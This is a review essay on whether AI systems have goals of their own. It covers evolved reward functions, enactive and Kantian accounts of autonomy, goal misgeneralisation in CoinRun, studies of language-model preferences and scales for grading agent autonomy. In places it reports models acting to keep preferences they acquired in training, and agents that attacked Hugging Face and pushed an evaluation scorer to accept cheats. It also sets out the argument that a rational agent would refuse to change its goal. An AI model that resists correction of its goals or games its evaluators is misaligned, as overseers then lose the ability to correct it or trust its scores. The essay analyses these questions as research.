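Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. In the version where food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, the best function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.05 for most hungry states, and −0.01 for being hungry with a box half open. So a hungry agent lost less by opening boxes than by doing anything else. It opened them during the first half of its life and learned the way to them, so it was ready when the food arrived. An agent given the best function that rewarded only eating mostly waited beside one box.

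The second experiment had a more extreme result. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and when the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The agent couldn't see a worm until reaching it. Its reward was a weighted sum of eating and novelty, where novelty was 1 − 1/c and c was the number of steps since the agent had last taken the same action in the same state.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
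|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because it kept predicting food where it had found food before and got stuck. With the best reward function, an action the agent hadn't taken for ten steps earned about 0.89, six times as much as a worm. The outer search selected agents for eating worms, but the agents that ate the most were mainly pursuing actions they hadn't taken recently.

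An objective can therefore differ from the designer's purpose in installing it, which weakens the idea that a robot's goal is "really" its designer's. The designer still influences the objective, though. Nobody chose the figure 0.989, but the researchers chose to count worms, and they made novelty one of only two things the agent could be rewarded for.

Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Eating contributes to fitness fairly directly and play indirectly, with many cases in between. They also think indirect rewards make up for an agent's limitations. In the box experiment, an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world and a suitable learning method could have done as well with a simple reward for eating.

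### Goals that come from staying alive

Another way to distinguish the woman from the robot is that she will die if she never eats. The enactive approach, which treats perception and thought as things a living creature does by acting in the world, gives roughly this answer. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026), a position paper from May, applies the approach to machines. Richard Sutton wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning with Barto, so this criticism of reinforcement learning comes from inside the field.

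On the enactive account, an autonomous system produces and maintains itself. A bacterium, for example, constantly rebuilds the membrane and the chemistry that keep it alive. Sugar is good for it because the rebuilding stops without food. The standard by which the bacterium does well or badly comes from its need to maintain itself, so nobody has to supply that standard.

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether its standard of success comes from the system itself. In supervised learning, the answer to both questions is no, because people provide the labels. A controller that holds a drone at a fixed height can continuously measure its error, but somebody else chose the height. A reinforcement learner can also judge a long course of action by its results, although its reward function still comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton regard curiosity and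 self-set goals as progress towards autonomy, but say that nobody has yet built a machine that is fully autonomous in the enactive sense.

They are too strict in saying that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without external signals. He and colleagues successfully trained models on the models' own checks of their arithmetic. But this result affects only the question about self-evaluation, because the puzzle still determined what counted as a correct answer.

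The enactive account has a good reply to the analogy with evolution. Sugar is good for a bacterium because of how the bacterium works now, whatever its history, so it would also be good for an identical bacterium assembled in a laboratory. The account therefore allows a designed machine to have goals of its own, but only if the machine's existence depends on them. A cleaning robot built to avoid low battery doesn't meet this condition, because a flat battery leaves it undamaged and somebody can recharge it later.

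It is less clear what would be enough. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned, but leave the question open. The account also explains hunger better than most human goals. Skipping lunch to finish a mathematical proof doesn't maintain the body, and a hunger strike harms it. One could widen "self-maintenance" to include keeping up a way of life, but then a robot that protected its habits might also qualify.

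Some of this disagreement comes from using "autonomy" in two senses. *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) separates behavioural autonomy, which roughly concerns what a system can do by itself, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether it makes and sustains itself. Researchers who study behaviour tend to play down the difference between robots and organisms, while those who study constitution tend to treat it as absolute. Both can be right about the same robot, but the distinction doesn't show that a system must sustain itself for its goals to be its own.

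### Goals that come from a history

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, base ownership of an objective on the individual's past experience. They want an account that covers people and most higher animals without requiring an agent to be alive or conscious. They also don't think staying alive is enough, because a single-celled organism maintains itself, yet its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on its species and not on anything it has learned.

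According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, every autonomous system starts with goals it didn't choose, and it doesn't matter whether they came from a programmer or from nature. An agent can then develop new goals while pursuing the original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then start cracking every object it finds. These new goals are "authentic" because they come from the monkey's own history, its abilities and what its surroundings allow.

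This also affects how well we can predict an agent. Somebody who knows capuchins can say that a young one will probably try to open things, but not which things, because that depends on that monkey's past. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't think the language models of 2024 met the standard, mainly because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. They make a partial exception for the characters in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled each character, and the character kept a record of its past and used it to make plans.

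Of these accounts, this one comes closest to how we usually talk about people. We don't ask whether a chemist's curiosity came from her genes before we call her interest in enzymes her own. But the account needs a way to distinguish a formative history from a manipulative one. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require that an agent's actions aren't the product of "manipulative or distorting influences", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines individual autonomy in nearly the same words. A trainer who chooses every room that a robot enters, so that it ends up fond of the vault, has given it a history of its own but has also largely determined the result. Parents do something similar when they choose a school, and the definition doesn't settle when such influence becomes manipulative.

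Another difficulty arises if an engineer copies a year of one robot's memories and learned habits into a new robot. The two now behave alike, but only the older one lived through the year. If a goal is authentic only when it comes from the individual's own past, the same goal is authentic in the older robot but not in the new one.

### Can a machine change its final goal?

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Totschnig reserves "full autonomy" for what Kant described as giving oneself the law. This requires more than adopting new goals within an old framework. On his view, a fully autonomous agent could decide by itself to devote itself to knowledge or justice, for example, so an agent with a final goal that it can never change wouldn't qualify.

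Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, have argued that a rational machine would never make such a change. Their argument goes like this:

1. The agent has a final goal, and it ranks every action by how well it expects the action to serve that goal.
2. Replacing the goal is one of the actions it could take.
3. If it replaced the goal, it would afterwards work towards the new one.
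4. It would then achieve less of what it is aiming at now.
5. It has to judge the change by its present goal, because it doesn't yet have the new one.
6. So it ranks keeping the goal above replacing it, and keeps it.

Bostrom's example is a machine that maximises paper clips. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make a million clips. If it switches to stamps, it expects to make ten clips and a million stamps. It counts only clips, so it compares a million with ten and doesn't switch. The argument allows exceptions. If a stamp collector offered to make two million clips in return for the switch, the machine should accept.

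Totschnig thinks the argument rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on his article, sets out two of his objections. One is that a goal needs interpretation. A very intelligent machine would understand what paper clips are for, and it is hard to imagine it holding rigidly to a list of measurements instead of revising its idea of a clip. The other is that goals get their authority from values. An agent that came to understand the world and itself better could judge its final goal by its values and replace it. Totschnig claims only that this is possible in principle, not that anyone can build such a machine today.

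The objection about interpretation is weaker than it looks, because an agent can understand the purpose of a goal without adopting that purpose. People can know that we evolved to like sugar because it provides energy, and still put calorie-free sweetener in their coffee. A machine could likewise know that paper clips are for holding paper together and go on making them after offices had stopped using paper. Dennis also finds such a rigid superintelligence hard to imagine, but isn't convinced that it is therefore impossible.

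The objection about values is more serious, although it may only move the problem to a higher goal. If a machine gives up making paper clips because they no longer benefit humanity, benefiting humanity looks like its real final goal, and it hasn't changed that. Dennis describes such a hierarchy of goals and expects that Totschnig would still deny the machine full autonomy, because the top goal stays fixed. But a person who revises her aims also has to judge them by something. If she can keep her deepest values and still count as autonomous, it is hard to see why the machine can't.

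Dennis rejects the standard argument for different reasons, based on how programs make decisions. Some planning systems have no quantity to maximise, only a goal they can achieve, which might be to have enough paper clips. Other systems have too little time to compare every action, so they accept the first one that is good enough. If "good enough" means 80 points and the first action such a system evaluates is a change of goal that scores 82, it will make the change without evaluating the option of keeping its goal, which would have scored 95.

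Even a machine that always tries to maximise its objective has to rely on predictions, which can be wrong because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. The machine might therefore change its objective by mistake, through an action it expected to be harmless.

These points refute the claim that an intelligent machine will never change its goal, but they give less support to the claim that it is fully autonomous. A robot that accidentally overwrites its objective while clearing disk space hasn't given itself a law, because it didn't choose the change. In the example with 80 points, the machine does choose the change, but it scores the change by its old goal and doesn't evaluate whether that goal was worth having.

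Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. A machine whose fixed objective was the good of humanity would take up and drop countless smaller goals, and most observers would call it fully autonomous. She accepts that maximising paper clips seems a very weak sort of autonomy, but thinks the richness of the objective may matter more than whether the machine can replace it. If designers could also build in values that stayed fixed, a machine might be both fully autonomous and reliably friendly, provided the designers stated those values accurately.

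### Acting for reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, also start from Kant, but they argue that a truly autonomous machine couldn't behave unethically. They criticise the definitions by Franklin and Graesser and by Luck and d'Inverno for treating autonomy as independence. An independent machine might still behave unethically, for example by putting its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner.

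Hooker and Kim begin their argument with what makes something an action. A hiccup has causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. When a man holds his breath to stop the hiccups, we can explain his behaviour by events in his brain and also by his reasons, which are that hiccups are annoying and he has heard that this works. Hooker and Kim call behaviour autonomous only if it can also be explained by reasons, which must be coherent but needn't be good.

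They add that coherent reasons have to apply to everyone. If a reason justifies my doing something, it also justifies anyone else it applies to in doing the same. Suppose I lie because deceiving people is convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and mine wouldn't work. My reason defeats itself, so it can't explain what I did, and my lie isn't an autonomous action. The test does allow some lies. Office workers told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. They wanted to avoid giving the family away, and they would have achieved this even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them.

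For a machine, the test depends on stating the real reason. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance that uses its siren to save time on trips that aren't emergencies. Its program contains a separate rule for each route and hour. Each rule would hardly affect other drivers if everyone followed it. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, drivers would stop moving aside. A neural network's output doesn't count as a reason either, because it only causes the behaviour. An autonomous machine would have to produce reasons and test them. It wouldn't need feelings or curiosity, and it wouldn't matter who gave it its goals.

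The argument fails, I would say, at the step from "this reason can't justify the act" to "this reason can't explain it" — 

a step that ordinary wrongdoing seems to contradict. Suppose a man tells his employer that he is ill so that he can go to the races. His lie doesn't pass the test, but when his colleagues hear about the races, they understand perfectly well why he called in sick. If his lie were no more an action than a hiccup, it would also be hard to see why anyone should blame him for it.

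The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law, from personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong. Hooker and Kim's conclusion may hold for moral autonomy, but a machine with only personal autonomy could still carry out a careful and selfish plan. Refusing to call it "truly autonomous" wouldn't make it safer. Hooker and Kim accept that merely independent machines can be dangerous, so their argument works better as advice about what to build than as a prediction of how autonomous machines will behave.

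### One curious robot

A designer might program a museum robot to seek novelty and give it no way to change that objective. After a year, the robot might go every Thursday to a loading bay the designer has never heard of, because it has learned that new crates arrive then.

| View | Is the curiosity the robot's own? | What would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | The designer's role doesn't rule it out, since evolution built in human curiosity | They offer no test of ownership |
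| Rafiee and Sutton | No, because the standard of success came from the designer | Whether the robot had to explore to keep itself going |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | The curiosity came with the robot, but the Thursday visits could be its own goal | Whether the visits grew out of its individual history |
| Totschnig | Not in the full sense | Whether it could decide that novelty wasn't worth pursuing |
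| Dennis | Possibly, though so simple an objective suggests weak autonomy | How rich its objective and values were |
| Hooker and Kim | The source of the curiosity doesn't matter | Whether it could give a coherent reason for its visits and test it |

Several of these answers would change if the designer altered what the robot could do with the novelty formula. If the robot could examine and replace its objective, Totschnig would have much less reason to deny it full autonomy, even though the designer had installed both its curiosity and its ability to give that curiosity up. Moving the formula from the robot to a separate computer would change none of the answers.

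## Do systems trained from outside acquire objectives of their own?

The cleaning robot that learned from a trainer's points still cleans after the trainer has left, although nobody wrote an objective into it. Its training record doesn't establish that it wants clean floors or that it wants points. Language models raise the same question, because their developers train them on human text and then on rewards, without writing down a goal for the finished model to pursue.

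### What a reward changes

In the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, the reward is a multiplier in an update to the policy's parameters, θ:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more likely. R is the reward that followed, and α sets the step size.

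Suppose that a single parameter, θ, sets the probability that the robot brushes up a crumb instead of driving past it, according to the formula 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, the robot does each half the time. If it brushes up the crumb and the trainer gives it ten points, then with a learning rate α of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of brushing rises from 50 to about 62 per cent. The ten points change nothing else. The policy doesn't receive them as an input, and the update doesn't record why the trainer gave them.

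After millions of these updates, the robot might do whatever brings reward, even in situations it never met in training. It might instead pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, such as the rattle of crumbs in the dust bag. Or it might have many habits with no single aim. Any of these outcomes could have produced the same scores in training.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we shouldn't expect an agent to be a "reward optimizer", meaning one that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and these were probably about rubbish. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. If the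 robot later works out what the button does, it will decide whether to press it based on the aims it already has, and pressing it doesn't put rubbish in the bin.

One objection is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people care more about food, friends and their own children than about how common their genes are.

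This reply shows that we can't infer what an agent pursues just from what its trainers rewarded, but not that reward optimisers are unlikely. Turner's essay is mainly about methods that adjust the policy directly, and he accepts that an agent might care about reward to a lesser degree. In a 2025 note, he adds that he hadn't understood how language models would change the argument. A language model has learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it could think about reward early on, and training could strengthen those thoughts.

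### Bottle caps and red doors

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because the designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. LeCun's planning agent would be an optimiser by design. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with neural networks that become optimisers in training without anyone planning it.

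They use three terms for the objectives involved:

- The base objective is the criterion that the training procedure uses to select a system, such as the trainer's points.
- The mesa-objective is the criterion that the trained system uses in its own internal search, if it has one. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*.)
- The behavioural objective is the one that an observer would infer from what the system does.

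Even a brick has a behavioural objective if we allow trivial ones such as "behave like a brick", but it has no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between plants and people, both of which evolution selected. Most plants only carry out responses that evolution selected, but people can also plan, so they can do things it never selected for, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

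In another of their examples, an agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. It gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same rewards in these mazes. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red boxes, it may go skilfully to a box. In that case, it can still navigate, but it no longer pursues what its trainers rewarded.

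### The coin at the end of the level

This was a thought experiment, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the effect in a real agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and became good at reaching the coin.

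The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It could still play the game, but it seemed to have learned "go right" instead of "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

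Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and holes. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. The researchers were promoting their own proprietary algorithm and scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, but their result for the ordinary agent supports the original finding.

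A small change in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The reward was the same throughout, so what the agent learned to pursue depended on the situations in which it had earned the reward.

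"Go right" doesn't fully describe what the agent learned, though. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor moved the agent through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The actor's moves fit the objective of going right, while the critic's estimates fit the objective of reaching the wall. Neither objective was to get the coin, and it is hard to say which one was the agent's.

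In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys, which had been a means to reward in training, had become more like a goal in itself.

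Langosco and colleagues also propose a test for whether behaviour like this should be called goal-directed. They compare how probable the behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions to what it sees. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. They calculated a probability of over 0.999 that a goal-directed agent had produced a path leading efficiently to where the target used to be, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start.

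This test measures only behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate an internal optimiser. An agent with just a habit of moving right and dodging enemies would also reach the end of the level. The CoinRun result therefore shows that an agent can competently pursue an objective its trainers didn't reward, if "objective" is used in Hubinger and colleagues' behavioural sense.

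### What language models choose

Researchers can simply ask a language model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of them to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B", and they presented each pair in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

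P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1, the kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84 per cent of the time.

One measure of coherence is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options. With the largest models, it happened less than 1 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the largest models named the option to which they gave the highest utility.

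These models only stated their preferences, and none received what it said it preferred. Some developers have tested what models choose to do. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has published tests of how its Claude models' choices of task depend on helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency. Wang and colleagues ran broader tests on 20 models from ten providers, and each model had to start the task it chose.

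In one test, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. They were more likely to choose the smaller number when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another test, they chose which questions to answer. They favoured questions that involved explaining concepts and avoided those to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A typical model would choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time. More capable models had more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with stated preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports choices that were at or near perfect on several standard tests of rationality, including one for circular preferences (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A). But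 Wang and colleagues mention a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent" because the training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, nearly all the models' favourite questions were "leisure" questions, which the researchers wrote by working backwards from what models produce when they can write anything. This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't vary the training, so they can't rule out training as the cause. A model that simply favoured the kinds of answer most familiar to it might make the same choices.

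### Wording, setting and character

How researchers ask the question can also affect the answer. Several models in Wang and colleagues' tests strongly tended to pick an option because of its position, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Mazeika and colleagues found more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and changed the labels on the options, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout. By contrast, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that different versions of a prompt about moral dilemmas changed models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. That study concerned moral advice, though, and models' preferences among tasks might be more stable.

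A model's preferences may depend more on the setting than on the exact wording of its instructions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested which of two countries models preferred when writing, for example, a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the kind of writing altered the preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did. The paraphrasing test used 63,000 answers from one Llama model for each wording. A model's preferences may therefore seem stable when researchers change only the phrasing, but still differ in another task.

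Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies how the method of asking affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences, describes a version of the choice in which models can also answer that they prefer the options equally or that it depends.

Some people interpret all these results as imitation, which would explain where the preferences came from but wouldn't show that the model lacks them. People write that falling poverty is good and asteroid impacts are bad, so a model trained on their writing will say so too. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that shared training data explains why larger models' utilities resemble one another. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's capuchin likewise has a taste for cracking things open that it picked up from other monkeys.

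Imitation is a more serious objection if a model can imitate many characters with different preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of this from the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. A pattern in this activity predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. Strengthening or weakening the pattern could change which task the model completed, so it wasn't just a by-product of the choice. The pattern normally gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones, but this reversed when the model was playing an evil character. The model seems to have something that works like a preference, but what it favours depends on the character it is playing.

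### Agents without a task

If a model has goals of its own, one might expect them to show when it has no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Each agent had a memory it could write to and could message a human operator, who normally only replied to its messages. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time, and an agent's last response in one cycle became a private note to itself for the next.

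In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 designed a routing method inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs in the program without being able to run it. In four runs, the agent experimented on its own thinking. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

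The agents were given instructions, so this is weaker evidence of lasting interests than it appears. The prompt told each one that it could "do what you want", but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. The operator's answers also guided the agents, for instance by telling the Gemini agent that it should generate its own goals. Szeider also used settings that make a model's output less random, which would tend to make its three runs alike, although Grok 4 still behaved differently each time. He thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did.

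*Read and Ignore* (November 2026), a larger study, found much less initiative in ten models that had access to records in public-service scenarios. Without a specific task, the agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs, but produced something or took up a task of their own in only 18.7 per cent. The study classes 80.3 per cent of the runs as idle. With an explicit task, the agents produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs, though they read the records in only half of them.

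The agents' surroundings seem to have made a difference. In these scenarios, the agent said it needed an instruction in 32.4 per cent of the open-ended runs, compared with 1.2 per cent in an empty test environment. Szeider's agents also worked in a nearly empty environment, which may be one reason they kept busy. A model trained to help people might reasonably treat office files as a sign that somebody would soon tell it what to do. Naming the relevant files without saying what to do with them made little difference.

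*Look Before You Leap* (2026) also reports that open-source models showed little initiative when placed in three environments without a task. They had up to 100 steps to explore but did so only to a limited extent. Exploring badly could make them worse at a later task.

### Stable preferences, lasting goals and final goals

Saying that a trained system has "its own goals" could mean that it has stable preferences, pursues the same goals in different contexts, or has chosen its final goals itself. The evidence for stable preferences is fairly strong if the setting and the character stay the same. Large models rank hundreds of outcomes with few contradictions, and they act on some of their preferences when choosing tasks.

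But a preference can be stable without being a goal. Someone may always choose tea over coffee and never go out of her way to get tea. One way to test whether a model's preferences act as goals is to give it the same task, change only whether success would lead to an outcome it prefers or one it doesn't, and compare how well it performs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes such an experiment and reports a gap between models' measured utilities and their behaviour. Wang and colleagues also mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' work by appealing to their preferences, with no reliable effect.

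There is some evidence of more persistent goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, though this doesn't show that the models would resist such a change. In other experiments, some models have acted to keep preferences they had acquired in training. METR, an AI-testing organisation, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation scored them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the agents' efforts to make the scorer accept cheats, so they weren't seeking that understanding for its own sake.

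The incident makes it harder to treat every trained agent as just a set of small habits, since the agents pursued an aim over several days. But they did so within one evaluation, and the aim was closely tied to the score, so the incident doesn't show that they would have cared about scoring in another setting. The CoinRun result has a similar limit, because the agent kept going right when the coin moved, but only in one video game. Trained systems can therefore pursue goals that their trainers didn't intend, and can keep doing so when some conditions change. But researchers haven't shown that today's language models generally carry one set of goals from one context to another.

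None of these studies shows a system choosing its own final goal. Szeider's agents chose projects, but a prompt had told them to explore. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) sets its own tasks because its designers built that step into its loop, and the paper says only that such agents appear to choose their own goals. To find full autonomy in Totschnig's sense, researchers would have to identify a system's final goal, show that the system had examined this goal and replaced it for its own reasons, and rule out that a new prompt had merely brought out a different character.

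## How is the autonomy of AI agents graded and measured?

Most scales of autonomy grade an agent's independence from its users, and only a few account for where its goals come from. This is because it is much easier to count how often people have to step in than to establish whether a system chose its own final goal.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Each of their five levels corresponds to a role the user can play. They illustrate every level with the same example, in which the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

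| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search queries and summarises reports on request | Makes the plan and controls all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does some tasks, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice along the way | Comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
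| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on something important | Supplies what is missing, and approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around any obstacle | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. A developer could make the level 5 version ask permission before each action without making it any worse at research. An agent with few abilities can also have a lot of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe one that can only use a calculator but runs continuously in the background, doing large numbers of sums without supervision.

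A developer can always reduce an agent's autonomy by adding an approval step, but removing one from an agent that can't finish the job alone will usually leave the job unfinished.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system, so a low autonomy level doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. For example, if a chatbot directs every step of a medical agent's work, the medical agent is at level 1 even if no person is watching either of them.

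To find an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by while the agent works on test tasks:

1. The evaluator chooses a pass mark, T.
2. The agent attempts the tasks without help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again while the user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4.
4. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches T. The record of what the user did then determines the level.

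If T is 80 per cent, an agent that scores 60 alone, 74 with approvals and 85 when it can also consult the user is at level 3. The test measures the least help the agent needs to succeed, and this depends on its capability as well as its design. A weak agent might fail the first round because it gets stuck, while a strong agent might fail because its developer programmed it to wait for an answer. An agent that asks questions but carries on when nobody replies could pass the first round and count as level 5, although it might consult people constantly in ordinary use.

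Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting, because either change could affect how often it needs human involvement.

### Autonomy as one grade among four

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each system four grades, one of which is for autonomy. It adapts the autonomy grades from the levels of driving automation. The "principal" is the person or group, or occasionally another machine, that directs the system.

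| Grade | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Act only as the principal dictates | Everything else |
| A.1: restricted | Carry out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: partial | Carry out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3: intermediate | Do most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
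| A.4: high | Do all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Oversees it in other circumstances |
| A.5: full | Do all tasks | Nothing |

The second grade, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. An intermediate impact earns E.2 in a simulation, E.3 where people have to act on the agent's output, and E.4 in the physical world. The other two grades are for goal complexity, from no goal (GC.0) to unbounded (GC.5), and generality, from no useful ability (G.0) to every cognitive task that people can do (G.5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply all four to some well-known systems:

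| Grade | AlphaGo, which plays Go | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo's driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, A.3, although Claude can operate a computer and AlphaGo can only play Go. Their other grades reflect this difference. AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Someone who counted only the moves as tasks would give AlphaGo a higher grade, and the scale has no rule for what counts as a task.

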